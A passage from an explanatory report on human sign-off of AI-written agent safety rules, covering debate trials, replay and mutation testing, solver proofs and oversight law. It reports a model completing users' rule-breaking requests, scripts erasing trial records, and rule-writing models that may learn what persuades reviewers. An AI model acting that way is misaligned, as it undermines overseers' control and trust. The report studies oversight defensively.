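Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, deal with fragile arguments more directly. Bob can either challenge one of Alice's claims or object that her whole argument depends too much on single claims. In their example, a statement counts as true if most of 99 research papers support it. Alice says two-thirds of them do. If the statement is actually false, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of the papers, so Bob can check one of her supporting papers at random and have a good chance of catching her:

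chance of catching her = (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4

If she had said that 50 of the 99 papers supported the statement, a single error could overturn her claim, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol lets him win by objecting to a claim this fragile.

This is a problem for safety rules, because "No harmful deletion gets through" is as fragile as a claim can be. One bad script makes it false. If one of the 500 scripts is unsafe, a single random check has a 1 in 500 chance of finding it. Alice could make the less fragile claim that at least 95% of the scripts are safe. If that were false, at least 26 would be unsafe, and 60 random checks would find one about 96% of the time. But a company with a valuable database is unlikely to be satisfied with a claim that allows up to 5% of its scripts to be unsafe. A good critic should do better than random checks, though the theory doesn't guarantee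 it.

### How have people done in trials?

Early debate trials had mixed results. In 2022, debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a story. Longer debates worked better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where the debaters could quote from a story the judge could not see in full. Judges did better with debate than with "consultancy", where a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

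In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with language models as the debaters. Judges, both human and AI, became more accurate as the debaters got stronger. Recchia and colleagues note that a stronger single adviser made judges less accurate, because they agreed with it more often even when it was wrong. This is a good argument for giving a reviewer two opposing models instead of one persuasive one. But in these trials, debaters could often settle a point by quoting the story, which contained the evidence. A reviewer has no such text to show that an agent will never find another way to delete a folder.

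Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested a simpler kind of help in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They reported that people who chatted with an unreliable model did much better than the model alone or people without help. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who continued past one exchange were less likely to be right. Recchia's team suspects that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, and this advantage shrinks as models improve. People reviewing rules may keep some of it because they know things like which folders belong to a colleague.

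Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies with questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, chosen so that participants would know little about them. Each question had two possible answers, and participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. In both studies it was right on 75% of the questions.

In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, spending about seven minutes on a question. They guessed, talked to the model and then answered again. Their final accuracy was 71%, lower than if they had accepted the model's original answers. Half of them had also read arguments for both answers before the conversation, much like a very short debate. This made no clear difference overall (73% against 69%), but these participants did better on the questions the model got wrong, which matter most for safety. The researchers had not planned to compare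 the groups on those questions.

The second study gave people far more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw the model's answer and its reasoning. Half also received a list of questions from the model that they could research to check its answer.

| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
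| Model alone | 75% |
| People who saw the model's answer | 74% |
| People who also received its research questions | 73% |
| Ten people with no AI help | 73% |

Each freelancer did about 16 hours of research, at 20 minutes a question, but was no more accurate than someone who accepted every answer unread. Experts thought only about 40% of the model's research questions were likely to help, which may explain why the list of research questions didn't help. Only ten people worked without AI help, too few for a firm comparison, but two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the model's answers.

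The freelancers also became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. This happened even in the group offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. They suggest that people may have grown more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. Similarly, a rule reviewer could confirm that an exception mentions the right folder and command, and then feel surer that it is safe.

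One remedy would be to hide which answer the model prefers, but this would be difficult in rule review because the reviewer knows that the change came from a model, which presumably favors it. Reviewers also have a harder task because, unlike the freelancers, they aren't shown two possible answers to choose between, such as "the rule covers every payment tool" and "the rule omits store credit".

The newest human trial is more encouraging about debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half began with a mistaken belief about their topic. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

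Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but stayed roughly the same with a single adviser (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the debate group still ended only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. It also started ten points below the single-adviser group, so part of its gain may just make up for bad luck at the start.

Combining several people's judgements seemed to help. When Carro and colleagues pooled the votes of small groups and gave more weight to confident members, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not help. Individuals were right 61% of the time overall, but 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only 28% of judgements were that confident, so a company that accepted only confident verdicts on its rule changes would need another way to decide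 most of them.

Judging debates did not reliably help models. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. This matters because Irving and colleagues expected human time to be scarce and proposed training models to judge most debates.

Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were simple and that they wrote the statements themselves, without having experts check them. The debaters also had no stake in the result, because the researchers assigned their sides and did not train them to win. A model that writes safety rules may have learned from thousands of earlier approvals what persuades reviewers, and none of these human trials included such a model.

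More capable models may also make oversight harder. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with four games between players of unequal ability, involving social deception, debate, hidden backdoors in code, and war. They gave players Elo ratings, which predict how often one player will beat another, as in chess. They used these to calculate when a chain of overseers, each supervising a somewhat stronger system, would succeed. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the overseen system became stronger.

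The backdoor game is the closest to rule review, since one side tries to hide a fault from the other. The debate results may be too optimistic because the questions did not get harder as the players improved, as Recchia and colleagues point out. Better judges may simply have known more of the answers.

### Can people judge only the disputed points?

Supporters of debate can argue that a reviewer doesn't need to understand a whole rule, only the last point in dispute. The 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate gives the example of a large pull request. One AI system defends the code and another claims that a function returns the wrong value. They narrow the dispute to a library the function uses, and then to whether the production version of that library matches its documentation. A person can check this without reading the rest of the code.

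Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how little a judge would have to read. Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong:

bits the judge reads ≤ log₂(number of steps) + 3

For a computation with 1,048,576 steps, the judge reads at most 23 bits (single yes-or-no values), using 20 to locate the disputed step and three to check it. This assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

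Even a much less impressive version would help the two reviewers with 200 changes a week. If reviewing each change meant settling one disputed point in three minutes, they would need ten hours instead of 50. They could spend the remaining 30 hours on the hardest cases.

But a debate alerts the reviewer to a problem only if a debater raises it. If Alice and Bob both overlook `issue_store_credit`, the reviewer may settle some minor point correctly and still approve a rule with a serious gap. The risk is greater if both debaters are copies of one model, as in the trial by Carro and colleagues. Using different models should help somewhat, and so should having the reviewer list the agent's tools before the debate starts.

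Some questions also stay difficult however finely the debaters divide them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn about "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Current oversight methods assume that one person can judge each small part clearly and correctly, but Bowkis and colleagues expect experts to disagree about some parts. Splitting up a task still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, though the paper treats how often this is true of AI safety research as an open question.

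Scalable oversight can probably help with most of the technical questions about the temporary-file exception. A reviewer can find out which version of a library is running or how the check treats two targets. It is less likely to help with the case of a developer who leaves a week's results in `/tmp` and expects them to be there on Monday. Two debaters can establish that the exception would lead to the files being deleted, but somebody still has to decide whether the developer or the company should bear the risk of losing them.

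Reviewers also need a policy for debates that settle nothing. Judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* could express low confidence, and the paper suggests that in the worst case they could decide only when one side has proved its point. For the temporary-file exception, this would mean keeping the old rule and accepting more false alarms. But if reviewers treated the `shutil.rmtree` branch the same way, an unresolved argument about false alarms would leave a known gap unfixed.

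## Can tests, proofs and trial runs replace reading the rule?

Anyone can run the rule and see which commands it blocks, while a debate about the temporary-file exception may settle nothing. A company could replay old actions through the rule, alter it to see whether its tests catch the change, run it beside the old rule, or prove that some property holds for every possible action. These methods catch faults that careful readers miss, but they all depend on somebody making the right choices.

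### Replaying recorded actions

In a replay, software runs the new rule over a log of past actions and compares the results with labels marking each action or run as safe or unsafe. Ma and colleagues test every candidate edit this way in AutoSpec. For the temporary-file exception, a replay would list each deletion that the old rule blocked and the new one allows. That list would be much more useful than a summary such as "tightened the deletion rule".

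A clean replay can miss rare harms. Suppose the exception would have allowed 1,000 logged deletions, none of them harmful. If 3 in every 1,000 such deletions did harm, a log of this size would still have about a 5% chance of containing no harmful ones. For agents that make 10,000 such deletions a week, that rate would mean 30 harmful ones a week, which the replay can't rule out.

The log may also lack facts that the check needs. The text of `rm -rf /tmp/build/cache` doesn't show whether `/tmp/build` was a symbolic link to somebody's project at the time. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) tested a gate that approves or blocks agents' shell commands, and found that its decisions depended on the state of the file system. The gate normally classified all 61 cases in its main test set correctly, but wrongly allowed two after an earlier run had left the test files in the wrong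 state.

Test results also depend on the choice of records. In AutoSpec's code tests, GPT-5.1-Codex wrote the harmless programs from prompts designed to make them resemble the dangerous ones without triggering the security checks. Ma and colleagues consider this a hard test for false alarms, but everyday programs may well cause more false alarms because nobody has written them to avoid the checks.

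An edit can also raise the score on the records used to choose it while making the rule worse on others. Ma and colleagues tried a version of AutoSpec without the step that learns which conditions matter. This version accepted an edit only if it improved the score on the learning records. On other records, its rules caught 32% of the dangerous code runs, while the expert rules it started from caught 97%. A company should therefore set aside some records for a final test.

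### Altering the rule or the actions

Mutation testing measures how well tests catch mistakes in a rule. Somebody makes a small change to the rule, such as replacing an AND with an OR, and runs the tests again. If every test still passes, the tests cannot detect that mistake.

Suppose the temporary-file exception has two tests. The rule should allow `rm -rf /tmp/scratch` and block `rm -rf ~/project`. The unaltered rule passes both.

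| Alteration | Test that fails |
|---|---|
| Remove the exception | `rm -rf /tmp/scratch` |
| Reverse it, so that only temporary files are protected | Both |
| Require only one of a command's targets to be temporary | Neither |
| Judge a path by its name, without following symbolic links | Neither |

The last two changes are serious faults, and a company that relied on these tests would miss them in its rule. It needs at least two more tests, one that runs `rm -rf /tmp/scratch ~/` and one that deletes something inside `/tmp/link` when that link points to the home directory.

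Jing found similar gaps in a much larger set of tests. Of 50 altered versions of the gate, four passed every test. One did not follow symbolic links when it read the list of files an agent had declared it would change, and no test included such a link. Another left `su`, a command for switching user accounts, off its list of privileged tools. Whether the tests caught one more version depended on which files were on the disk, and deleting a single decoy file raised the share of alterations caught from 92% to 94%.

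*One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) tests Oathpost, a system Shaw built to check agents' tool calls. Oathpost runs two separate programs that interpret the same policy, and makes no decision if they disagree about which rules a call breaks. Shaw made hundreds of small changes to these programs and the code they share. In 66% of the altered versions that ran, the two programs disagreed on at least one test. Another 25% passed every test, though some of those changes may not have affected how the policy worked. Five faults in the shared code made both programs wrong in the same way, and Shaw caught them only because someone had written down the right answer beforehand.

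Testers can alter the actions as well. For the temporary-file exception, they could add a second target, write the same path in another way or replace `rm` with `shutil.rmtree`, and check that the verdict changes only when the effect does. Shaw generated 1,360 unusual tool calls and found a fault that the hand-written tests had missed. When a call contained a whole number of about 9 quadrillion or more, the part of Oathpost that connects to coding agents did not check the call against the policy. Some sessions refused the call without recording a decision, while others did not stop it. Reading the policy would not have revealed the fault, because the policy itself was correct.

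A policy can also pass a test for the wrong reason. When Shaw removed the arguments from requests before the policy saw them, the decision stayed the same in 97 of 217 cases. Only a comparison with the original request revealed the fault.

Mutation testing can take very little computing time. *Text2NGAC* (2026) describes a test of software that verifies access rules that language models extract from written policies. The researchers planted eight kinds of error, such as an extra or missing permission, and found a gap they had unknowingly shipped in their own verifier. Each dataset took about 18 seconds on one processor. However, mutation testing mostly finds gaps near what the rule already covers. If neither the refund rule nor its tests mention `issue_store_credit`, changing the rule's $500 limit won't reveal the omission.

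### Running the new rule beside the old one

A parallel trial checks the new rule against real actions as they happen, without enforcing it. Oathpost's "observe" mode, much like AWS's log-only mode, records what the policy would have decided and lets every action proceed.

That suits an extra restriction but not the temporary-file exception, because the agent would lose the old rule's protection during the trial. The company should instead keep enforcing the old rule and record where the new one would give a different result. In the invented set of 100 actions from the start of this report, the results differ for 28 deletions, 26 of them harmless and 2 dangerous. A person who examined 40 such cases, chosen at random from a busy week of similar work, would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous deletion, though they would still have to recognise it.

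Unlike a replay, a trial uses the files and links that exist when the agent acts. It can also reveal problems that have little to do with the rule's wording. Jing ran 65 scripts with and without the gate. Twenty-five scripts had effects that the policy should have prevented when run without the gate, and none did with it. All eight harmless scripts still ran with the gate. But the gate flagged comment lines in all eight for human review, so they would have been blocked if the software had also stopped every command flagged for review.

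The agent must not be able to change the trial's records. In Jing's runs without the gate, one script erased 47 earlier results by emptying the results file. The company should also compare the number of actions with the number of recorded verdicts, which would expose a fault like the one Shaw found with large numbers.

Even a careful trial covers only what happens during it. If no agent encounters a symbolic link in `/tmp` that week, the trial provides no evidence about links. The old rule also still blocks the agent's deletions, so nobody learns what the agent would do after one succeeded.

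### Proving a property

A proof can cover actions that no agent has taken yet. The usual tool is an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true or proves that none exist.

Agent-C, the system of Kamath and colleagues, uses a solver called Z3 to check each tool call before it runs. One of their examples forbids an agent to delete `/root`, the administrator's home directory:

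for every call to `rm` with path p: p ≠ "/root"

If the agent proposes `rm` with the path `/root`, Agent-C adds p = "/root" to its record of the session. The solver finds that this contradicts the rule, so Agent-C rejects the call and makes the model try again. For rules about the order of actions, the formula also covers earlier calls in the session.

In Kamath and colleagues' tests on shop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 93% of ordinary tasks without Agent-C and 100% with it. On 17 tasks in which a user tried to get the agent to break the rules, it completed the harmful request 29% of the time without Agent-C and never with it. It also finished slightly more of the ordinary tasks with Agent-C (80% instead of 77%). With one of the open models, the extra checks made tasks take 44% longer on average.

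As with the gift-card rule, a formula can be looser than the policy behind it. The formula in the `/root` example compares text, so it would allow an agent to delete `/root/`, the same directory with a slash at the end. For the temporary-file exception, Agent-C would have to rely on a function written by the tool's developer to check whether the file is temporary, and no proof covers that function. Agent-C also assumes that no other program changes the files between the check and the deletion.

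Amazon's Cedar Analysis works on the policy itself, before an agent does anything. As *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains, it turns each set of policies into a formula and has the solver search for a request that one set allows and the other doesn't. To compare an old and a new version, the question is:

is there any request that the new policies allow AND the old policies block?

If the new policies allow no request that the old ones denied, the change can't have given an agent any new permission. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* (2025) describes four possible results from comparing old and new policies: the new ones are equivalent, more permissive, less permissive, or more permissive in some ways and less in others. The analysis translates the policies into logic, and AWS has proved that this translation is correct, so the result should match how the policies behave in service.

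Cedar Analysis is good at catching misleading edits. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* (2026) describes a policy that allows bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. An edit changes the exception so that it applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The extra condition makes the policy look stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount it would not have got before. Cedar Analysis labels the change "More permissive".

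It would give the temporary-file exception the same label, but the reviewer already knows that the exception allows more deletions. They want to know whether all of those extra deletions are harmless, and they have to turn that question into something a solver can check.

Suppose the property to be proved is "the agent can delete only files in `/tmp`". If the exception depends on an attribute called `isTemp`, the proof fails, because a file in the home directory could also have that attribute. The developer could rewrite the exception to cover any path that begins with `/tmp/`. The solver can then prove that every path the exception allows begins with `/tmp/`. But `/tmp/../home/ana` also begins with `/tmp/`, and it leads to Ana's home directory from the debate example. The agent could therefore still delete her files even though the proof is correct.

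### When the specification is wrong

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this kind of mistake survives a proof. The system first builds a target from a written policy. The target has "floors", which are requests the finished policy must allow, and "ceilings", which limit what it may allow. A person or a model approves the small pieces that make up the target. Another model then writes the policy, and Cedar's solver checks it against the target. If the policy fails, the model usually gets an example of a request the policy handled wrongly and tries again.

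The researchers tested this on 200 written requirements for which they had a correct policy. AutoCedar finished 197, and all of them passed their proofs, but only 178 matched the correct policy. In the other 19, the target was wrong, and 17 of those targets required the policy to allow something that the correct policy forbids.

This is still much better than having the same model write the policy directly, which gave the right result in 132 cases. But about one in ten proved policies was wrong. Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements were more explicit than most, so the rate could be higher with real company documents. They have not yet tested the system with people approving the pieces, so it isn't clear how many of these errors a human reviewer would catch.

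In one of Vatsa and colleagues' examples, a musician wants members of her band to be able to download a new album. A model could give each user a role and let anyone with the role "band member" download it. The solver would accept this, but a reviewer would have to notice that it also lets members of every other band download the album. Vatsa and colleagues point out that no later check can detect the mistake, because all of the checks use the same definition of a band member.

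The temporary-file exception has the same weakness. AutoSpec writes it with a condition called `is_temp_file`, a small program that returns yes or no. If that program checks for the letters `tmp` anywhere in the path, it will treat `~/clients/tmp-contracts` as disposable. The rule will look fine to someone who reads only the condition's name, and it will pass a replay unless the log includes such a folder.

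At 15 minutes each, a reviewer could read all of AutoSpec's conditions for one domain in four to six hours. Nobody would have to repeat that review for each rule built from the conditions, but somebody would have to check a condition again whenever the code behind it changed.

The reviewer also has to compare the tests and the target with the agent's full list of tools. AutoCedar checks only the kinds of action that the written policy allows or restricts. AutoSpec's edits can change a rule's conditions but not which tool the rule applies to. If an agent gets a new tool for deleting files, neither system will extend the old protection to that tool unless someone changes the policy or the rule.

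### When approvals become the answer key

Replays and trials need labels, and the easiest source is people's past decisions on permission prompts. Ma and colleagues propose using these decisions once a system is in use, although in their experiments people labelled the runs specifically for that purpose. An invented example shows how using approvals as labels could go wrong.

Suppose a log contains 1,000 actions, 30 of them dangerous, and people stop 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did. Assume for now that people approve all 970 harmless actions. If approval counts as proof that an action is safe, about 4 of the dangerous actions are labelled "unsafe" and the other 26 are labelled "safe".

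A perfect rule would block all 30 dangerous actions and nothing else. According to the labels, however, 26 of those 30 blocks are false alarms:

apparent precision = 4 ÷ 30 = 13%

| Rule | True precision | True recall | Apparent precision | Apparent recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks all 30 dangerous actions | 100% | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| Blocks only the 4 that people refused | 100% | 13% | 100% | 100% |

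A system that learns from these labels would favor the second rule. It would add exceptions for conditions that the 26 approved actions share. If many of those actions deleted folders with `tmp` in the name, the temporary-file exception would look like a clear improvement. It would also pass a replay on the same log and a mutation test whose expected answers came from the same approvals.

The mistake would also be hard to undo. Once the exception takes effect, agents stop asking about those deletions, so people can no longer refuse them. The learner would receive evidence of its error only if somebody noticed the missing files and reported them.

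More careful people would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. In this example, the apparent precision of a perfect rule equals the share of dangerous actions that people stop. At 90%, the learner would still count three dangerous actions as false alarms. Refusals aren't reliable labels either. If people also refused 3% of the harmless actions, the log would contain about 29 mistaken refusals and 4 correct ones.

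Real users may do better than Anthropic's testers, but a company can check before it accepts an exception by having someone who doesn't know the original decisions relabel the alleged false alarms. There are only 26 here, so even at 15 minutes each, relabeling them would take six and a half hours.

### Which rules can pass without a reader?

A rewritten policy is safest to accept unread when a solver has proved it equivalent to the original. If a model splits a long policy into three shorter ones and Cedar Analysis finds that they allow exactly the same requests as before, a person adds little by comparing them line by line. In an example from AWS, the analysis caught a rewrite of this kind that looked equivalent but stopped people from viewing their own private photos. This kind of analysis works only for languages designed for it. Langflow's guards are in Python, which is much harder to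 analyse, so a company that uses them would have to rely on tests.

Tests are often enough to approve rules that only add restrictions, too. The `shutil.rmtree` branch can't allow any deletion that the previous version blocked. It could still interrupt useful work, and it adds five false alarms per 100 actions in the invented set, but a replay and a short parallel trial would reveal most of these interruptions. A restriction needs a reader if blocking the wrong action could do serious damage, for example by preventing an agent from restoring a backup.

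Simple limits are also well suited to testing. If a rule requires a manager's approval for refunds above $500, tests at $500, $500.01 and $5,000 would catch the extra zero from the earlier example. Somebody has to take the expected answers from the company's policy, because a model that misread the limit would repeat the mistake in its tests. These tests would justify accepting the number, but not the choice of tools that the rule covers.

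A person usually needs to review a rule that gives an agent more freedom, unless the change provably stays inside a boundary someone has already approved. An example of such a boundary is permission to delete files in one folder that the agent's software creates for each session. The temporary-file exception has no such boundary. Tests can show that it handles two targets and symbolic links correctly, but someone who knows how the company uses `/tmp` still has to read `is_temp_file` and decide whether the files it identifies are safe to delete.

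## When does the law count a signature as human review?

Most companies could start using the temporary-file exception without breaking any law on human review, even if nobody signed it. Those laws mainly cover decisions about people, such as refusing someone a loan, and AI systems that could do serious harm. But if a model writes rules for an agent that screens job applicants or freezes bank accounts, a court or regulator may ask what the person who signed the rules knew and whether they could have refused to sign.

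### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act keeps most of its requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that sifts CVs. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the requirement for human oversight. A provider, the company that develops a system, must design it so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
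- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- bring the system to a safe stop

The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, chooses those people. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they need competence, training, authority and "the necessary support". Neither article mentions time. A lawyer could argue that support includes enough time, but a company that cut its reviews from 15 minutes to two would not break any explicit limit.

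The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control. Separate confirmation matters because working in pairs did not help Skitka's participants.

These requirements do not apply yet. The EU had planned to apply them to uses such as hiring from August 2026 and to regulated products from August 2027. It has postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amending law. Private companies' older systems stay exempt unless their design changes significantly on or after the new dates, so a large enough AI-written patch could bring an old system under the Act.

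The amendments did not change either oversight article, but they weakened a more general duty to train staff. Companies must support their employees' understanding of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. They also see a mismatch in the Act, which requires the provider to make overseers aware of the bias even though it occurs at the deployer and stems partly from the overseers' motivation and the way their organisation works. For example, a provider can display a warning but can't stop a bank from giving each reviewer 80 rules a week.

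Neither article requires a company to show that its overseers catch errors. Article 14 says people must be able to oversee the system "effectively", but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily establish this. Laux and Ruschemeier add that automation bias is hard to prove, because often nobody knows what the right decision would have been. Planting a known fault avoids that problem, but the Act doesn't require it. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, teams point to an organisation chart and assume it is enough. A chart may show who has authority, but not whether they use it.

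### Was a person really involved?

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally gives people the right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. The article does not apply if a person is genuinely involved in the decision.

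Under the AI Act, human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", according to draft guidelines quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). A company therefore can't avoid that classification by adding someone to click "approve", but doing so might take the system outside Article 22 of the GDPR altogether.

Europe's data protection authorities said in guidance first adopted in 2017 that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, must consider all the relevant data, and must make more than a token gesture. The guidance sets no minimum review time and does not require testing whether reviewers catch mistakes.

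The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 in April 2023, in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and said that its risk team had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court found that the human role Uber had shown was little more than symbolic. The drivers also had no chance to give their side before losing their accounts. The court found that Ola had made some decisions about drivers automatically, including deductions from their pay.

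The Uber ruling suggests that a company needs evidence of what its reviewers did, not just a named team. But a court can examine that evidence only after somebody sues. Penalties can also be large. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores for lenders. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. A human signature at the end may therefore not be enough if the machine's output has largely settled the result. But the test measures the machine's influence rather than the reviewer's care, so a careful reviewer who usually agrees with an accurate model could look as dependent on it as one who checks nothing.

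### The UK's new test

The UK has replaced its version of Article 22. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that since 5 February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has made it easier for companies to make solely automated decisions, provided they put safeguards in place. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

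The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) is draft guidance on what those words mean, from the Information Commissioner's Office, then the UK's data protection regulator. (ADM is automated decision-making.) The reviewer must:

- assess the decision before it takes effect, while it can still change
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
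- take the relevant data into account

This applies to every decision about a person, so spot checks aren't enough because they leave some decisions unchecked. The company should also keep a record of how the reviewer was involved. Such a record would have helped in a dispute like Uber's, although a record that someone looked at a file doesn't show that they would have noticed a mistake in it.

The ICO, which became the Information Commission in September, still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming in mid-November (*AdTech 3.0*, 2026). Companies seem to need that guidance, since the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that they apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

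### Singapore asks whether the oversight works

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is guidance, not law, but it is specifically for AI agents. It recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. Reviewers should have expertise in the subject, know how agents commonly fail, and receive short, clear requests that state the risk. For high-risk actions, a company can require reviewers to give written reasons for approvals as well as rejections.

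Under the framework, companies should also audit regularly whether human oversight works. It suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, and looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. These are useful warning signs, but planting faults to see whether reviewers catch them would be better evidence, and the framework doesn't suggest it.

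One of its case studies shows how a clear explanation can leave something out. Tencent's coding agent proposes a command that copies a database to a backup file with the day's date in its name. According to the explanation, the database will not change and this is "a read-only operation". That is true of the database, but the command also writes a file. If a backup with the same name already exists, the command will replace it without warning.

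| | Competence | Authority | Information | Time | Evidence that reviewers catch errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Necessary competence and training | Can override or stop the system | Its abilities and limits, and how to interpret its output | Not mentioned | Not required, though oversight must be effective |
| GDPR and European guidance | Competent to change the decision | Can change the decision | All the relevant data | No minimum | Not required |
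| UK draft guidance | Suitably trained and qualified | Can change the decision | The relevant data and the system's logic | Before the decision takes effect, with no minimum | Not required, but the company should record the person's involvement |
| Singapore's framework | Expertise in the subject | Can approve, reject or edit | A short request that makes the risk clear | Companies should track response times | Regular audits recommended, using indirect signs |

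All four cover most of the first two conditions in the provisional test of meaningful sign-off, which are that the reviewer understands the item and has the authority to refuse it. They are weaker on time, and none requires a company to show that the reviewer would refuse a bad item, which is the third condition.

### A rule signed on Monday, an account frozen on Thursday

Suppose a model writes this rule for a bank's agent:

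freeze the account if the fraud score is above 0.8

Suppose a compliance officer at a bank studies an AI-written rule for an agent for an hour on Monday and signs it. On Thursday the agent freezes a customer's account, and nobody at the bank looks at the case first. The UK draft guidance gives such a freeze as an example of a decision that can be significant. It also states that designing or building a system is not meaningful human involvement, because design happens long before any decision about a particular person. The same reasoning seems to apply to approving a rule, so Thursday's decision would still be solely automated, however careful the officer was on Monday.

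The guidance treats very simple rules differently. In its example, a business decides in advance which payment cards it accepts, so software that rejects the others is only applying a human decision. That reasoning works when a person chose the rule. It is much less clear that the decision was human if a model chose the rule and a person clicked "approve" without reading it, and the example doesn't settle that question.

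The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) point out that not all software is an AI system under the AI Act. A fixed constraint that blocks refunds above $500 probably isn't an AI system, because it doesn't infer anything, while a classifier like the one in Claude Code's auto mode probably is. Neither becomes high-risk just by limiting an agent. But Enzai, a company that sells AI governance software, quotes a passage from the guidelines that treats linked agents as one high-risk system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. A model that writes rules for a hiring agent could well be part of such a system, and the provider would then have to make the whole system open to oversight.

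A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system it bought can also take on the provider's obligations. A bank that lets a model keep rewriting the limits on its credit-scoring agent could therefore become the provider without anyone deciding that it should. A two-line edit may not look substantial on its own, so someone has to track the combined effect of the edits.

Singapore's framework comes closest to covering rule changes themselves. It recommends that companies define which changes trigger a review, because a small change to one agent can affect others connected to it. It also advises against letting people give an agent more permissions than they have. Under that principle, an employee who can't delete customers' records couldn't sign an exception that lets an agent delete them.

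The UK may fill part of the gap. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reports that the regulator asked about agents' security, their logs and who counts as the "controller", the organisation responsible for the personal data. It will use the answers to develop a statutory code. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, reports that the regulator's technology director has already said agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". If the temporary-file exception led an agent to delete customers' records, the company would still be responsible for failing to protect them, whether a person or an AI wrote the rule.

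### False comfort and misplaced blame

Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The policies still give agencies a reason to adopt flawed algorithms, since a person will supposedly correct the mistakes. Green would instead have an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say.

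He was writing about government, but the argument extends easily to a company that lets a model write its safety rules. The assurance that "a person approves every change" may persuade a worried customer or board member to accept a system they would otherwise have rejected, even if nobody has measured how often that person catches a bad change.

Madeleine Clare Elish focuses more on who gets blamed after an accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the people who operate automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the crash of Air France flight 447, after which much of the criticism fell on the pilots, although automation had shaped both their training and the situation they faced.

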